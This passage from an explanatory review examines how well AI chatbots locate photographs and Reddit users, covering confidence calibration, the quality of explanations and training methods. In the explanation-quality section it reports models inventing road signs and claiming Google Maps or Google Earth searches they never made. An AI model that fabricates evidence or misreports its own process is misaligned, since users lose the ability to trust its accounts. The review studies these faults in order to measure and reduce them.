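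*The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)* (2026) estimates where Reddit users live from their words, the forums they use and when they post. It tests the estimates again after removing explicit mentions of places, and checks whether the confidence values are calibrated. A username test could use the same approach, scoring "ania_krakow" separately from names that contain no place. But ISAAC's labels come from what users said about themselves, which can be wrong, as it was for some of the accounts that Chuai and colleagues studied.

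The sample should reflect a site's users and include enough emigrants, language learners, fans and joke names to show how each affects the answers. To check calibration at 80% confidence with a margin of error of 4 percentage points, researchers would need about 400 answers given at that confidence level.

Researchers should ask each chatbot for probabilities for several countries, once with "unknown" allowed and once without. They could compare its answers with a rule that always names the most common country among the site's users, and with a classifier like Jaech and Ostendorf's. They could also describe the account "solecito_92" as coming from a Mexican forum and then from an American one. If the probabilities barely changed, the chatbot would be ignoring the base rate.

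The comparison suggested for red pillar boxes would work here too, with "sunny_92" as the name without the clue. The accounts would have to be newer than the model's training data, and web search would have to be turned off. Otherwise the chatbot might recognise an account and answer correctly without inferring anything from its name.

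## Whether stated confidence and reasons reveal the errors

A chatbot that misjudges clues could still be safe to use if its wrong answers usually came with low confidence or visibly poor reasons, because users could then discard them. In tests on street photographs, some models stated noticeably lower confidence when they were wrong, while others stated nearly the maximum. The reasons were often a poor guide to accuracy too, because models sometimes cited features that weren't in the picture.

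### Was this photo taken here?

The most detailed test of confidence is GeoVerify, the companion task to GeoHint. Zhang and Wang give a model a street photograph and the name of a place, and ask whether the photo was taken within 150 metres of it. The model must answer yes or no and give a confidence between 0 and 1. Ride-hailing and delivery companies treat an arrival as complete at roughly this distance, so they might use such a check on a driver's photograph of a drop-off. Fact-checkers ask a similar question about captions, though for them the right city is often close enough.

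Zhang and Wang used 100 photographs from 90 sites in 30 cities. Some of the named places were within 150 metres, and the others were decoys between 150 metres and 6 km away.

The scoring comes from signal detection theory, a method for measuring how well a person or machine can tell two cases apart. The hit rate, H, is the share of true claims that the model accepts. The false-acceptance rate, F, is the share of false claims that it accepts. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", combines them:

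d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A model that accepts true and false claims equally often has a d′ of 0, and by convention a d′ of 1 counts as usable discrimination.

| Model | True claims accepted (H) | False claims accepted (F) | d′ for decoys 150–300 m away | d′ for decoys 3–6 km away |
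|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 93.5% | 35.1% | 0.68 | 2.36 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.2% | 13.1% | 0.32 | 1.95 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 44.4% | 18.8% | 0.51 | 1.13 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 70.4% | 43.8% | 0.24 | 1.07 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.7% | 61.1% | 0.22 | 0.82 |

For Gemini, z(93.5%) is 1.51 and z(35.1%) is −0.38. The difference, d′, is about 1.9 for all the decoys together. Zhang and Wang calculate d′ separately for each distance because a place across town is much easier to reject than one around the corner.

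No model reached a d′ of 1 for the nearest decoys. Gemini did best, but the published figures imply that it accepted about 79% of them, compared with 93.5% of the true claims. It was therefore only about 1.2 times as likely to say "yes" to the right place as to one a street away, so its "yes" is very weak evidence for the exact address.

Ranking the models by plain accuracy would be misleading. The published rates imply that about 108 of the claims were true and 941 were false, so a program that always answered "no" would be right about 90% of the time. Claude Opus 5 would score about 83% and Gemini about 68%, although Gemini was better at telling true claims from false ones at every distance. Opus 5 would score higher because it answered "no" more often, even rejecting more than half of the true claims.

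Gemini's "no" was therefore more informative than its "yes", while the reverse was true for Opus 5. Across all distances, Gemini was about ten times as likely to answer "no" to a false claim as to a true one, but only 2.7 times as likely to answer "yes" to a true claim as to a false one. For Opus 5, the corresponding ratios were 1.6 for "no" and 3.6 for "yes".

Zhang and Wang also checked that the models were using the photographs. When they replaced each picture with one from a different continent, the models accepted 5% of the claims overall, and with a plain grey image the models accepted none. Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 18.1% of the claims with the swapped pictures, while the other four accepted between 0% and 3.5%, so Haiku's answers seem to depend less on what the picture shows. Most of these models can reject a place on the wrong continent when a user asks them directly to check it.

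### How sure the models were of false claims

Zhang and Wang found that models stated a confidence of 0.8 or more in 83.8% of their false acceptances. The share varied widely between models.

| Model | False acceptances at 0.8 or more | Median confidence in false acceptances |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 100% | 0.95 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 99.5% | 0.95 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 97.6% | 0.95 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65.0% | 0.85 |
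| Claude Opus 5 | 9.8% | 0.60 |

These percentages leave out the correct answers, as do the fact-checkers' counts of errors. We can't tell whether the chatbots were overconfident without knowing how often a confident "yes" was right.

The figures for Qwen3-VL 8B are complete enough to set an upper limit on how often its confident acceptances were right. It confidently accepted 177 false claims and accepted about 48 true ones. Even if it was confident about all 48, only about 21% of its confident acceptances (48 of 225) were right.

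That comparison is a little unfair, because about nine claims in ten were false and the prompt didn't indicate this. If true and false claims had been equally common, the model's "yes" would have been right about 70% of the time, which is still below 80%, so the model was overconfident on that assumption too. If 95% of claims were true, as they might be among honest drivers, a "yes" would be right about 98% of the time. A confidence of 0.95 could then be reasonable, but mostly because of the drivers' honesty and only slightly because of the photograph.

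Opus 5 looks much better than Qwen because it usually stated low confidence in its errors. If a company ignored every "yes" below 0.8, it would remove about nine in ten of Opus 5's false acceptances. It is unclear how many correct acceptances would remain, and Opus 5 accepted fewer than half of the true claims to begin with. Zhang and Wang ran Opus 5 on about a third of the trials because it cost much more. The published rates imply that it judged about 36 true claims and made about 41 false acceptances. Four of those false acceptances were at 0.8 or more, so the 9.8% figure is a rough estimate.

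Across all five models, the median stated confidence was 0.95 for correct acceptances and 0.85 for false ones. Part of this gap may reflect differences between the models, since Claude Haiku 4.5 made the most false acceptances and tended to state lower confidence than Gemini and Qwen. For Gemini and both Qwen models, the median for false acceptances was also 0.95, so their confidence in correct answers could not be much higher.

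Zhang and Wang decided before the experiment that the result would count as informative only if the d′ for all models together was below 0.5 for the nearest decoys and above 1.5 for the farthest. The values were 0.33 and 1.20, so they reported the result as inconclusive. The models differed too much for the combined d′ values or the 83.8% to describe them well.

### 84% confident and 87% accurate

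*GeoGuessBench*, an informal online benchmark, reports a more favourable result. Its models "claimed 84% average confidence and were accurate 87% of the time". Fifteen models each gave coordinates, a country and a confidence from 0 to 100 for each location, which was shown in four Google Street View images covering all directions.

The site lists no author, gives the number of locations as 100 in one place and 73 in another, and leaves failed responses out of the scores. It also doesn't define "accurate". The 87% doesn't match the country accuracies on its leaderboard, which average about 80%, and the calibration errors don't match them either. Gemini 3 Pro's average confidence was 98% and it named the right country 95% of the time, which would imply a calibration error of at least 2 percentage points, but the site reports 1.2. "Accurate" may mean guessing within some distance of the true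 location, or the calibration figures may cover a different set of answers.

We can still compare each model's confidence with how often it named the right country. These are seven of the 15.

| Model | Average confidence | Right country | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74% | 53% | +21 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 86% | 66% | +20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 78% | +12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 90% | +10 |
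| Gemini 3 Flash | 94% | 94% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | 84% | −15 |
| o3 | 69% | 93% | −24 |

On this measure, ten of the 15 models were more confident than accurate, four were less confident than accurate, and one had confidence that matched its accuracy. The overall average looks good partly because underconfident models, such as o3, offset overconfident ones. It therefore understates the overconfidence that a person using only GPT-4o Mini would encounter.

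The negative differences may not be a fault. Models had to give a single confidence score along with coordinates and a country, so one that was confident of the country but not the town might reasonably have answered 69%. Because we don't know what the score referred to, we can't tell whether o3 was underconfident or was rating its more precise guess, which is harder to get right.

A single model's average confidence can also match its average accuracy even when it is badly wrong about particular pictures. In an invented example, a chatbot is asked to locate 100 photographs. In 80 of them a legible sign names the place, and the chatbot states 80% confidence in each answer and gets all 80 right. The other 20 show only a weak cue, such as a red postbox, and it states 100% confidence in each answer but gets only four right. Its average confidence and accuracy are both 84%, but it stated 100%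 confidence in all 16 of its wrong answers.

The expected calibration error, which groups answers by stated confidence, would reveal this, at 32 points. *TimeSpot* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether models can infer where and when a photograph was taken, uses another measure that would also reveal it. This measure withholds every answer below a confidence threshold, then records the share of answers that remain (coverage) and their error rate (risk). If confidence is useful, raising the threshold should lower the risk. For the invented chatbot, keeping only the answers at 100% confidence would raise the risk from 16% to 80%.

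Even grouping answers by confidence can miss a systematic fault. *Seeing Is Not Sharing* (2026) tested Qwen3-VL 8B on 13,077 yes-or-no questions about what two people with different maps have in common. When the model was shown both maps, its calibration error was 17 points overall, but 9 points where the correct answer was "yes" and 40 where it was "no". Adding the maps reduced the overall error from 25 points with text alone, but made the model's confidence much less reliable when the correct answer was "no".

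This test used the model's internal probabilities instead of its stated confidence, and it did not involve geolocation. But the same thing could happen when users ask whether a caption is true. If most captions in a test are accurate, a model that confidently agrees with all of them will look well calibrated, and its errors will fall on the false captions that users most need it to catch.

Leaving out unanswered questions can affect calibration figures, as it seems to have affected o4-mini's reported accuracy. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025), a general study of stated confidence in vision-language models, measures calibration on factual questions using only the ones a model attempted. Two models with the same calibration error may therefore have answered very different sets of questions.

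### Confidence that barely depends on the reasons

If a chatbot writes out its reasons, assesses how strong they are and then states its confidence, replacing good reasons with poor ones should change its stated confidence a good deal.

*The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* tested whether a model's stated confidence depends on its written analysis. It varied parts of the analysis and measured how much the probabilities of the possible confidence scores changed, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical. For Qwen3-VL 8B, the divergence for the visual confidence score was 0.1 or less in about 64% to 73% of cases, so the model would usually have given nearly the same score with a different analysis. After training with *VL-Calibration*, a method designed to improve stated confidence, the share was 70% to 79%, so the training didn't make the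 score depend more on the written analysis.

A confidence score can be informative even if it doesn't depend on the written reasons, because the model may base it directly on the picture. But a "90%" after a list of clues isn't necessarily the model's estimate of how strong those clues are.

*VL-Calibration* also examined wrong answers with relatively high confidence among 1,000 answers reviewed by hand. Most often, the model had misperceived a visual feature or described one that didn't exist. In the remaining cases, it had relied on prior expectations over the evidence in the picture. The paper counted any combined confidence above 0.40 as high, so many of these answers may not have sounded very sure. Still, the result suggests that inventing a detail does not reliably make a model less confident.

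### The clues that champions cite

To provide a standard for judging a model's reasons, Talreja, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *GeoRC*, collected 800 explanations for 500 GeoGuessr scenes from three expert players, including the 2025 world champion, Radu Casapu. The experts listed the features they used to identify each location and the places where those features occur.

The researchers then had models locate the same scenes and explain their answers. A second language model, which saw only the text, scored from 0 to 100 how closely each point in an explanation matched the expert's points. Precision measures how well the explanation's points match the expert's, recall measures how well the explanation covers the expert's points, and F1 combines the two.

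For comparison with the scores, Talreja and colleagues added explanations that couldn't depend on the picture. They gave a language model the country and city but not the picture, and asked it to write reasons.

| Who wrote the explanation | Right country | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, compared with one another | 90.0% to 97.3% | 55.1 | 56.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.2% | 49.6 | 43.4 |
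| GPT-5 | 88.4% | 49.7 | 42.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 77.8% | 46.2 | 43.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 69.4% | 24.0 | 29.1 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 58.4% | 22.3 | 24.0 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 64.4% | 26.8 | 22.4 |
| Language model told the place but not shown the picture | | 27.9 | 18.1 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right country slightly more often than the weakest of the three experts, but its reasons matched the experts' reasons much less closely than the experts' reasons matched each other. The experts' agreement with each other, an F1 of 56.7, is the fairest target because two good players can reach the same answer from different clues.

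The three small models in the table had lower precision than the language model that never saw the picture, but somewhat higher overall scores because they mentioned more of the features the experts had used. Knowing the name of a place is enough to write an explanation whose points match an expert's about as well as the points in these models' explanations do. A plausible list of local features is therefore poor evidence that a model saw any of them.

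Models that gave better reasons also didn't always give better answers. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost the same F1 score, but GPT-4.1 named the wrong country two and a half times as often. A user comparing their explanations would have had little warning of this difference.

The F1 score measures how closely a model's explanation resembles an expert's, so it is an imperfect measure of truth. A model loses points for citing a real feature that the expert left out, and gains them for inventing one that the expert happened to cite. Talreja and colleagues tried a judge that was given the picture and might have caught inventions, but its scores correlated less well with those of human graders (0.50) than the text-only judge's did (0.69). The experts also had a few advantages, such as the game's compass and recognisable traits of the Street View camera.

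### Invented signs and imaginary searches

In the lowest-scoring explanations, Talreja and colleagues found models inventing details to support their conclusions, including road signs with text in a particular language and buildings identified as specific factories in another country. They don't report how often this happened.

Some details were real but much less distinctive than the model claimed. In one scene, Gemini 2.5 Pro called a white roadside post with an orange reflector the "most definitive piece of evidence" and described it as the standard German design. The road was in Czechia, and the same kind of post is used in several countries. A user who checked the picture would have found the post and might have felt reassured.

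Other explanations included details that barely help identify a location. Llama 3.2, for example, got the country right when it answered Victoria, Australia, but it cited a blue sky with white clouds and a well-maintained road as support.

Models also described searches they couldn't have made. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported faint Cyrillic letters on a blurred bus stop, matched them to the Ukrainian town of Zolotonosha and added that Google Maps had confirmed the exact location, although it had no access to Google Maps. For the Australian scene, Qwen3-VL reported using Google Earth to place the road in New Zealand, both in "the Canterbury region" and on the North Island. Canterbury is on the South Island, so a reader with a map could have rejected this explanation without looking at the photograph.

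The models missed small details that the experts relied on. An expert recognised Norway from long dashes along the edge of the road, which are shorter in Sweden, and Panama from yellow and black stripes on the ends of a bridge. Talreja and colleagues suggest that such features may disappear when a model compresses the picture. If so, asking for a longer explanation wouldn't recover them, and the model could easily fill the extra space with something else.

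### Why invented details fit the right answer

James Hays, a GeoRC researcher, has asked why the details that models invent so often fit the correct location, when one might expect a made-up road sign to point to a random country. According to Georgia Tech (2026), Hays believes that the models don't reveal how they reached the answer. He thinks they recognise Italy, for example, from many features at once, and then produce evidence to support that answer, some of it real and some fabricated.

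Much of the puzzle would be explained if models guess first and then supply details to match. The best models named the right country about 90% of the time, so a detail invented to suit the guess would also suit the true country about 90% of the time, even if nothing in the picture inspired it. That fit comes from the accuracy of the guess and doesn't make the detail more trustworthy.

This explanation is plausible because of how models produce text. Once a model has written "Italy", it becomes more likely to mention terracotta roofs and cypress trees, which often appear in descriptions of Italy. Talreja and colleagues observed that low-scoring explanations often began with the conclusion and then justified it. An explanation that names the country last might have the same fault, since the model could already favour a country before writing its name.

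Some details that a chatbot seems to invent may be exaggerations of real evidence in the picture. The lettering on a blurred sign, for example, could look more like Cyrillic than Latin even if no word is legible. If a model turned that faint evidence into a specific place name, the name would tend to fit the right country.

Wrong guesses could help distinguish between these explanations. If invented details come from the guess, they should fit the wrongly guessed country. If they are exaggerations of real evidence, some should still fit the true country and contradict the answer. The New Zealand answer for an Australian road fits the first pattern, but a few examples chosen for their errors can't show how common that pattern is.

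### Naming a country first and justifying it afterwards

Researchers can also study explanations by separating them from the answer. In *Where Do Vision-Language Models Fail?*, a paper for a workshop at the computer-vision conference CVPR, Bharadwaj, Vashist and colleagues (2026) tested nine small open models on about 168,000 street-level images. In a demonstration in the supplement, Qwen3-VL 4B first ranked the five most likely countries for each picture, and only then justified its choice.

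| True country | First choice | Evidence in the justification |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | India | Stone arch, arid landscape |
| India | India | Ancient temple, stone fortification |
| India | United States | Street sign, American-style lamppost |
| Bangladesh | India | Dense tropical forest |
| Canada | United States | Suburban homes, fire hydrant |
| United States | United States | Fire hydrant, utility poles |

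The last two rows show that a reason can be true and still give little support for the answer. The model cited a fire hydrant for both pictures and answered the United States both times. Fire hydrants are common in both the United States and Canada, so they barely help tell the two countries apart. A user who checked the Canadian picture would find the hydrant and suburban homes just as the model described them, even though its answer was wrong.

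The researchers chose these six pictures to illustrate confusion between neighbours, so they aren't evidence of an error rate. In the main experiment, which used almost 50,000 GeoGuessr pictures, Qwen3-VL 4B named the right country 74.8% of the time. Of its wrong answers, 42.4% were countries bordering the right one, but 47.8% were at least three border crossings away. For LLaVA-Vicuna 7B, a weaker model, only 8.5% of wrong answers were bordering countries.

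Bharadwaj and colleagues also asked whether each error was visually reasonable. For every wrong answer, they found the five most similar pictures in the collection and checked whether any came from the country the model had named. For 44.4% of Qwen3-VL 4B's errors, at least one did. When the model placed a Malaysian street in Singapore, for example, all five pictures were from Singapore. When it placed another Malaysian scene in Brazil, none of the five was from Brazil.

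The 44.4% figure may be somewhat inflated, because about a fifth of the GeoGuessr pictures came from the United States. When a model wrongly answers "United States", there is a good chance that the five nearest pictures include an American one, even if the scene doesn't look especially American. The figures for the two other collections were only 8.3% and 17.1%.

The ranked lists were more useful than the justifications as a warning of error. Qwen3-VL 4B's top five included the right country for 88.5% of the GeoGuessr pictures, and for about 54% of those where its first choice was wrong. For the Canadian street, Canada was second on the list, but a user who saw only "United States" and the reasons for it would not have known that.

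But the model gave the same list for the Pakistani and Indian pictures: India, Pakistan, the United States, Australia and Canada. The last three are strange alternatives for an ancient stone fortification in South Asia, and they suggest that the model filled the lower places with countries that are common in its training data or in answers generally. The list for Bangladesh didn't include Bangladesh.

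### What a fluent explanation is worth

A fluent explanation is weak evidence that the answer is right, because models write equally fluent ones for wrong answers. It shows that the model can repeat what people say about a place. An explanation is more useful when it names a feature the user can check. The user has to find the feature in the photograph and then find out whether it is also common in the other likely places, which is easy to forget. The invented road signs would fail the first step, while the Czech roadside post and the Canadian fire hydrant would fail only the second.

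Experts tend to explain which places each clue leaves possible. In Georgia Tech's account, Casapu looks at a road scene and narrows the location to Spain or Portugal because a house has white walls and a red hipped roof. The trees resemble eucalyptus, which suggests northern Portugal or the Spanish region of Galicia. The signposts are flat and wide, which is common in Spain but not in Portugal, so he answers Galicia. A reader can see that the answer depends on the signposts, and that northern Portugal is the next place to check if they turn out to be Portuguese.

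A user can ask a chatbot where else each clue occurs, as Kelsey Piper did in her prompt for o3. The model may get that wrong too, or invent clues such as signposts and road signs. But the user can then see the claim on which the answer depends and check it. For example, pictures of Spanish and Portuguese signposts are easy to find.

A chatbot's location may still be right when a detail it cites isn't in the photograph. The best models in GeoRC named the right country about nine times in ten, and some of those correct answers came with fabricated evidence. But a missing detail can't support the answer, so the user can rely only on the model's general accuracy on similar pictures and any other clues that check out.

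## Why the confident errors arise and what reduces them

When a chatbot confidently names the wrong place, the error and the confidence may have different causes. Researchers have blamed the way developers grade models, prompts that demand an answer, training on human preferences, and strong associations between words and places. Some of these explain why a model names a place when it has little evidence, while others explain why it sounds sure. Remedies also differ in which fault they address, so a method that makes a chatbot right more often may leave its remaining errors as confident as before.

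### Grading that rewards guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace the origin of language models' confident errors to facts that follow no learnable pattern, such as people's birthdays. They argue that later training doesn't stop models from guessing because most of the benchmarks on which developers compete give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses when unsure therefore scores higher than one that doesn't, just as a student gains by filling in every blank on a test with no penalty for wrong answers.

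Their proposal is to tell the model a confidence threshold, t, and grade it accordingly. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −t/(1 − t). If p is the model's chance of being right, then

expected score for answering = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points and the expected score is 4p − 3. With t = 0, a wrong answer loses no points and the expected score is p, so any guess with a chance of being right has a positive expected score.

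| Best guess | Chance of being right | Expected score at t = 0.75 | Expected score at t = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mexico" for solecito_92 | 37% | −1.52 | 0.37 |
| "Portugal" for the sunny street | 40% | −1.40 | 0.40 |
| The country on a legible street sign | 95% | 0.80 | 0.95 |

Graders would also have to give less credit for coarser locations. "Europe" is almost certainly right for the sunny street, so giving it a full point would teach the model to name continents.

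The arithmetic proves that such tests reward guessing, but not that they made today's chatbots guess. OpenAI, where most of the researchers worked, published a suggestive comparison of two of its models alongside the paper. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, o4-mini was right 24% of the time, wrong 75% and declined 1%. GPT-5 Thinking Mini was right 22% of the time, wrong 26% and declined 52%. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini slightly ahead. With a 3-point penalty for each wrong answer, o4-mini would average −2.01 points per question and the newer model −0.56.

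Developers of geolocation models use similar incentives in training. *SpotAgent* (Jia, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gave its model 1 point for coordinates within 1 km of the true place, 0.75 at 25 km, about 0.2 just inside 200 km and nothing beyond that. An answer without coordinates also earns nothing, so a wild guess never scores worse than an abstention. *REVERSE* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2026) gave no location points to unreadable answers or to answers more than 2,500 km off, but added points for following the required format, which includes a final answer.

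Jia and colleagues also left out the photographs that were hardest for their model. They had it locate each picture eight times and dropped the picture if every attempt missed the distance threshold. A picture that the model has a 5% chance of locating on each attempt would be dropped about 66% of the time. Dropping these pictures makes training more efficient, since eight failures with the same reward give the model nothing to learn from. But those pictures could also have taught it to recognise when it can't locate a picture, if the reward had given any credit for that.

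*Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* (Xing, 2025) objects to the proposal to penalise wrong answers, arguing that users would abandon a chatbot that often said "I don't know". This may be true of abstentions, but the objection is weaker for an answer like "Portugal, at about 40%", which still gives the user a country to check.

Public benchmarks also can't fully explain how models behave. GPT-5.2 left most GeoGuessr scenes unanswered even under a scoring rule that favoured any guess over an abstention. A test without penalties for wrong answers gives "certainly Lisbon" and "perhaps Lisbon" the same mark, so the incentive that Kalai and colleagues describe is a better explanation of why a model guesses than of why the guess sounds certain.

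### When "unknown" is not allowed

A prompt can also require the model to guess. For their GeoHint task, Zhang and Wang wrote one prompt that allowed "unknown" as an answer for the neighbourhood and the most specific place, and 43.6% of the responses named no building. Their main prompt did not allow "unknown" and had the model report its doubts in separate confidence scores. With that prompt, 1.6% of responses named no building.

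The ban may not account for the whole difference, because the two prompts also described the building differently. One asked for the "most specific place or shop name" and the other for the main subject of the picture. Still, a fall from 43.6% to 1.6% is good experimental evidence that models name many more places when they can't decline.

Forcing a model to guess can increase its errors even if its ability to recognize buildings hasn't changed. Suppose a model names a building in 56 of 100 pictures and is right about 45 of them, so it makes 11 errors. If a new prompt forces it to guess in the other 44 and it gets 4 right, its total rises to 51 errors.

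Researchers have a sound reason for forcing answers. Models tend to give precise answers to the easier pictures, so a test that ignored unanswered pictures would make a cautious model look too accurate. Zhang and Wang chose the forced design partly to avoid this. They also suggest that forcing an answer may be why models repeat a user's hint, because a model that can't tell where a picture was taken must still name a place, and the hint supplies one. They didn't test this, but comparing how often models repeat the hint under the two prompts would be a simple way to do so.

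In SIGNPOST-BENCH, Li and colleagues' test with repainted signs, the prompt included "Do NOT refuse" and told the model to output only coordinates. If a model gave Sydney a probability of 30%, its answer could not include that figure.

Ordinary chat falls somewhere between these prompts, because a person who asks "where is this?" neither forbids "unknown" nor offers it as an option. The 43.6% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often a chatbot would decline in conversation. Some users press for an answer, as people did with the Istanbul hillside and the school in Minab.

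Many of the documented errors happened without any such demand. Nor does such a demand explain why models state high confidence. In GeoVerify, five models had to accept or reject a claimed location, and the prompt told them to express their uncertainty in the confidence score. Three of them still stated high confidence nearly every time they accepted a false location.

### Whether people reward an assured tone

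Developers commonly train chatbots on people's choices between pairs of answers. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those choices, and the chatbot learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If people prefer answers that sound sure, the chatbot may learn to sound sure even when it lacks the knowledge to justify it.

The best-known evidence is now dated. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared the model's internal probabilities on multiple-choice exam questions before and after this later training. The calibration error rose from 0.7 to 7.4 percentage points. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), Kaitlyn Zhou, Hwang and colleagues examined datasets of human choices used for training and found a bias against answers that expressed uncertainty.

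In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, first circulated in 2024, Leng, Huang and colleagues attached confidence scores to answers and found that the reward models they tested tended to favour high scores regardless of the answer's quality. When they corrected the reward for this bias, two small language models became better calibrated. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of models before and after training, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and the overconfidence fell.

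All of this work used text questions. The effect could plausibly be larger for photographs, because a person comparing "This is Lisbon" with "Portugal, at about 40%" often can't tell which is better supported and may choose the one that sounds more useful. No known experiment has tested preferences between location answers.

Preference training is now routine, so it alone also can't explain why current models differ so much. In GeoVerify, Claude Opus 5 rarely stated high confidence in its false acceptances, while Qwen3-VL 8B always did. The details of how each company does preference training, or something else in the training, must matter a good deal.

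### Place names against faint visual evidence

Models learn about places largely from text, where a name like "Casablanca" appears next to many facts about the city. Visual clues such as the shape of a kerb or the colour of the soil have no such name attached. Li and colleagues suggest one possible explanation for their SIGNPOST-BENCH results, which is that models' strong representations of named places outweigh these weaker clues. They add that training data may include few scenes with signs that deliberately contradict their surroundings.

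Experiments show that false signs affect models' guesses about the country or region as well as the coordinates. In an additional test, two models had to infer the country or region from the scene alone, note what the text suggested, and then choose between the two answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash still followed the false text in 37.7% of cases and GPT-4o mini in 56.8%.

How often a false sign misleads a model also depends on the kind of picture. All 20 models guessed a location within 50 km of the false place more often on YFCC4K, a collection of web photographs, than on Google street views. GPT-5 did so on 27.0% of the web photographs and 3.9% of the street views. The web photographs weren't much harder to locate before editing, with an average score of 44.2 compared with 46.3 for the street views. A street view almost always shows a road and its surroundings, so the models may have had more evidence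 that contradicted the sign. The signs may also have been larger or more central in the web photographs.

These results show that the effect exists, but not that learned associations cause it. The errors could also arise because trusting a street sign is usually sensible, or because the model loses small visual details when it compresses the picture. GeoHint offers some evidence against learned associations as the cause, because models repeated names that people rarely use for directions almost as often as names they commonly use. If the strength of a name's associations mattered most, one might expect a larger gap, although a name's usefulness for directions isn't the same as its fame. A better test would put famous and obscure place names on the same sign, with both places equally far away.

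*VL-Calibration*, from April 2026, provides clearer evidence that a model can be confident without any visual evidence. When researchers removed the pictures from mathematics problems that depend on them, the average confidence of Qwen3-VL 4B fell only from 0.93 to 0.70. Presumably the wording of the problems kept it high. Models may respond differently to location questions, since every model in GeoVerify rejected all the claims when shown a plain grey image.

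Associations seem to play a minor role in the confident errors that the same researchers sorted by hand, since most involved misperceived or invented visual features. But the categories overlap, because an association can cause a visual error. For example, a model might report Cyrillic letters on a blurred bus stop because it associates them with the scene.

### Training that rewards calibrated confidence

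If the reward for an answer ignores confidence, an obvious fix is to include it. VL-Calibration does this for models that state separate confidence scores for what they see and how they reason. The researchers trained Qwen3-VL models on 12,000 visual questions. The models attempted each question eight times, and training made attempts with above-average rewards more likely.

The main part of the reward is

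reward = correctness − 2 × (combined confidence − correctness)²

where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier penalty. A wrong answer at 90% confidence therefore scores −1.62, while one at 10% scores −0.02.

A smaller term evaluates the visual score. Nobody had labelled which of the model's descriptions were accurate, so the researchers estimated this from two measurements. They hid a random 80% of the picture and measured how much the probabilities of the words in the description changed. If "a red pillar box stands on the corner" stays just as likely with most of the picture hidden, the model is probably describing what it expects to see. They also measured how widely the model spread its probability over alternative words. A description counted as more certain if it depended on the picture and had few likely alternatives.

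This estimate is imperfect. In a test on 1,500 descriptions judged by another AI model, an accurate description received a higher estimate than an inaccurate one about 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The training still outperformed earlier methods. The table shows averages over 13 benchmarks for the 4B model. The last column gives the chance that a right answer received higher confidence than a wrong one.

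| Version of Qwen3-VL 4B | Right answers | Calibration error | Right answer ranked above wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 51.6% | 42.1 points | 52.4% |
| RLCR, an earlier method with one confidence score | 70.4% | 16.7 points | 69.4% |
| VL-Calibration | 72.7% | 9.8 points | 76.3% |

Before training, the model's confidence barely distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. Both methods made the model wrong less often and less confident when it was wrong. Most of the improvement came with RLCR, which already included a Brier penalty. Splitting RLCR's single confidence score into two made almost no difference until the researchers also trained the visual score, so just asking a chatbot for two scores is unlikely to help much.

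With VL-Calibration, average confidence on the mathematics problems was 0.83 with the pictures present and fell to 0.22 when the researchers removed them. With RLCR, it was 0.53 without the pictures. The model trained with VL-Calibration had learned to doubt answers that lacked visual support without doubting everything.

The 13 benchmarks cover mathematics, logic, counting and general knowledge, but not geolocation. The largest model had 30 billion parameters. Calibration was also much worse than average on some subjects. On MMMU-Pro, a set of difficult questions from many academic fields, the 4B model's calibration error fell only from 47.4 to 33.5 points. Locating a photograph also requires broad knowledge, so calibration could improve less than average on that task.

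The reward might cause a different problem with photographs, where the best answer often has less than an even chance. Leaving out the visual term, a model that honestly reports a chance q expects a reward of

q − 2q(1 − q) = 2q² − q

An honest answer of "Portugal" at 40% confidence scores −0.08 on average, slightly worse than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence. If the Brier penalty had the same weight as correctness, the honest answer would average the square of its confidence, or 0.16, and the incentive to give a wrong answer would disappear. Accuracy rose in the published tests, so the models don't seem to have exploited this on any significant scale, but developers who train on hard photographs should probably use equal weights.

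### Search and maps

Search can reduce errors by supplying evidence the model lacks. SpotAgent alternates between reasoning and tool calls, with a limit of six calls. It can enlarge part of the picture, search the web, or look up a place name's coordinates in Google Maps. For a blurred shopfront, it might enlarge the sign, search for the name, and then check whether the shop's address fits the rest of the scene.

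Jia and colleagues built their system to address what they call "confident but ungrounded predictions". They trained a model first on about 200,000 photographs with coordinates, then on about 6,000 recorded searches. They report that, on the roughly 3,000 photographs in Im2GPS3k, it was the most accurate of the methods that don't use a database of reference pictures. They also claim that its answers contain less invented evidence.

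The researchers selected the 6,000 searches from some 20,000 attempts, keeping only those that used the tools correctly and ended within 5 km of the true place. The model therefore learns from successful searches but gets no examples of a search that finds nothing useful and ends in "I can't tell". The later reward depends only on distance. This training can reduce the number of errors, but nothing in it would make the remaining ones less confident.

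REVERSE deals more directly with bad search results. After each search, the model must list the results it considers useful, and it can list none. Grok's errors about the Minab school show why this matters, because Grok treated footage of other attacks as a match.

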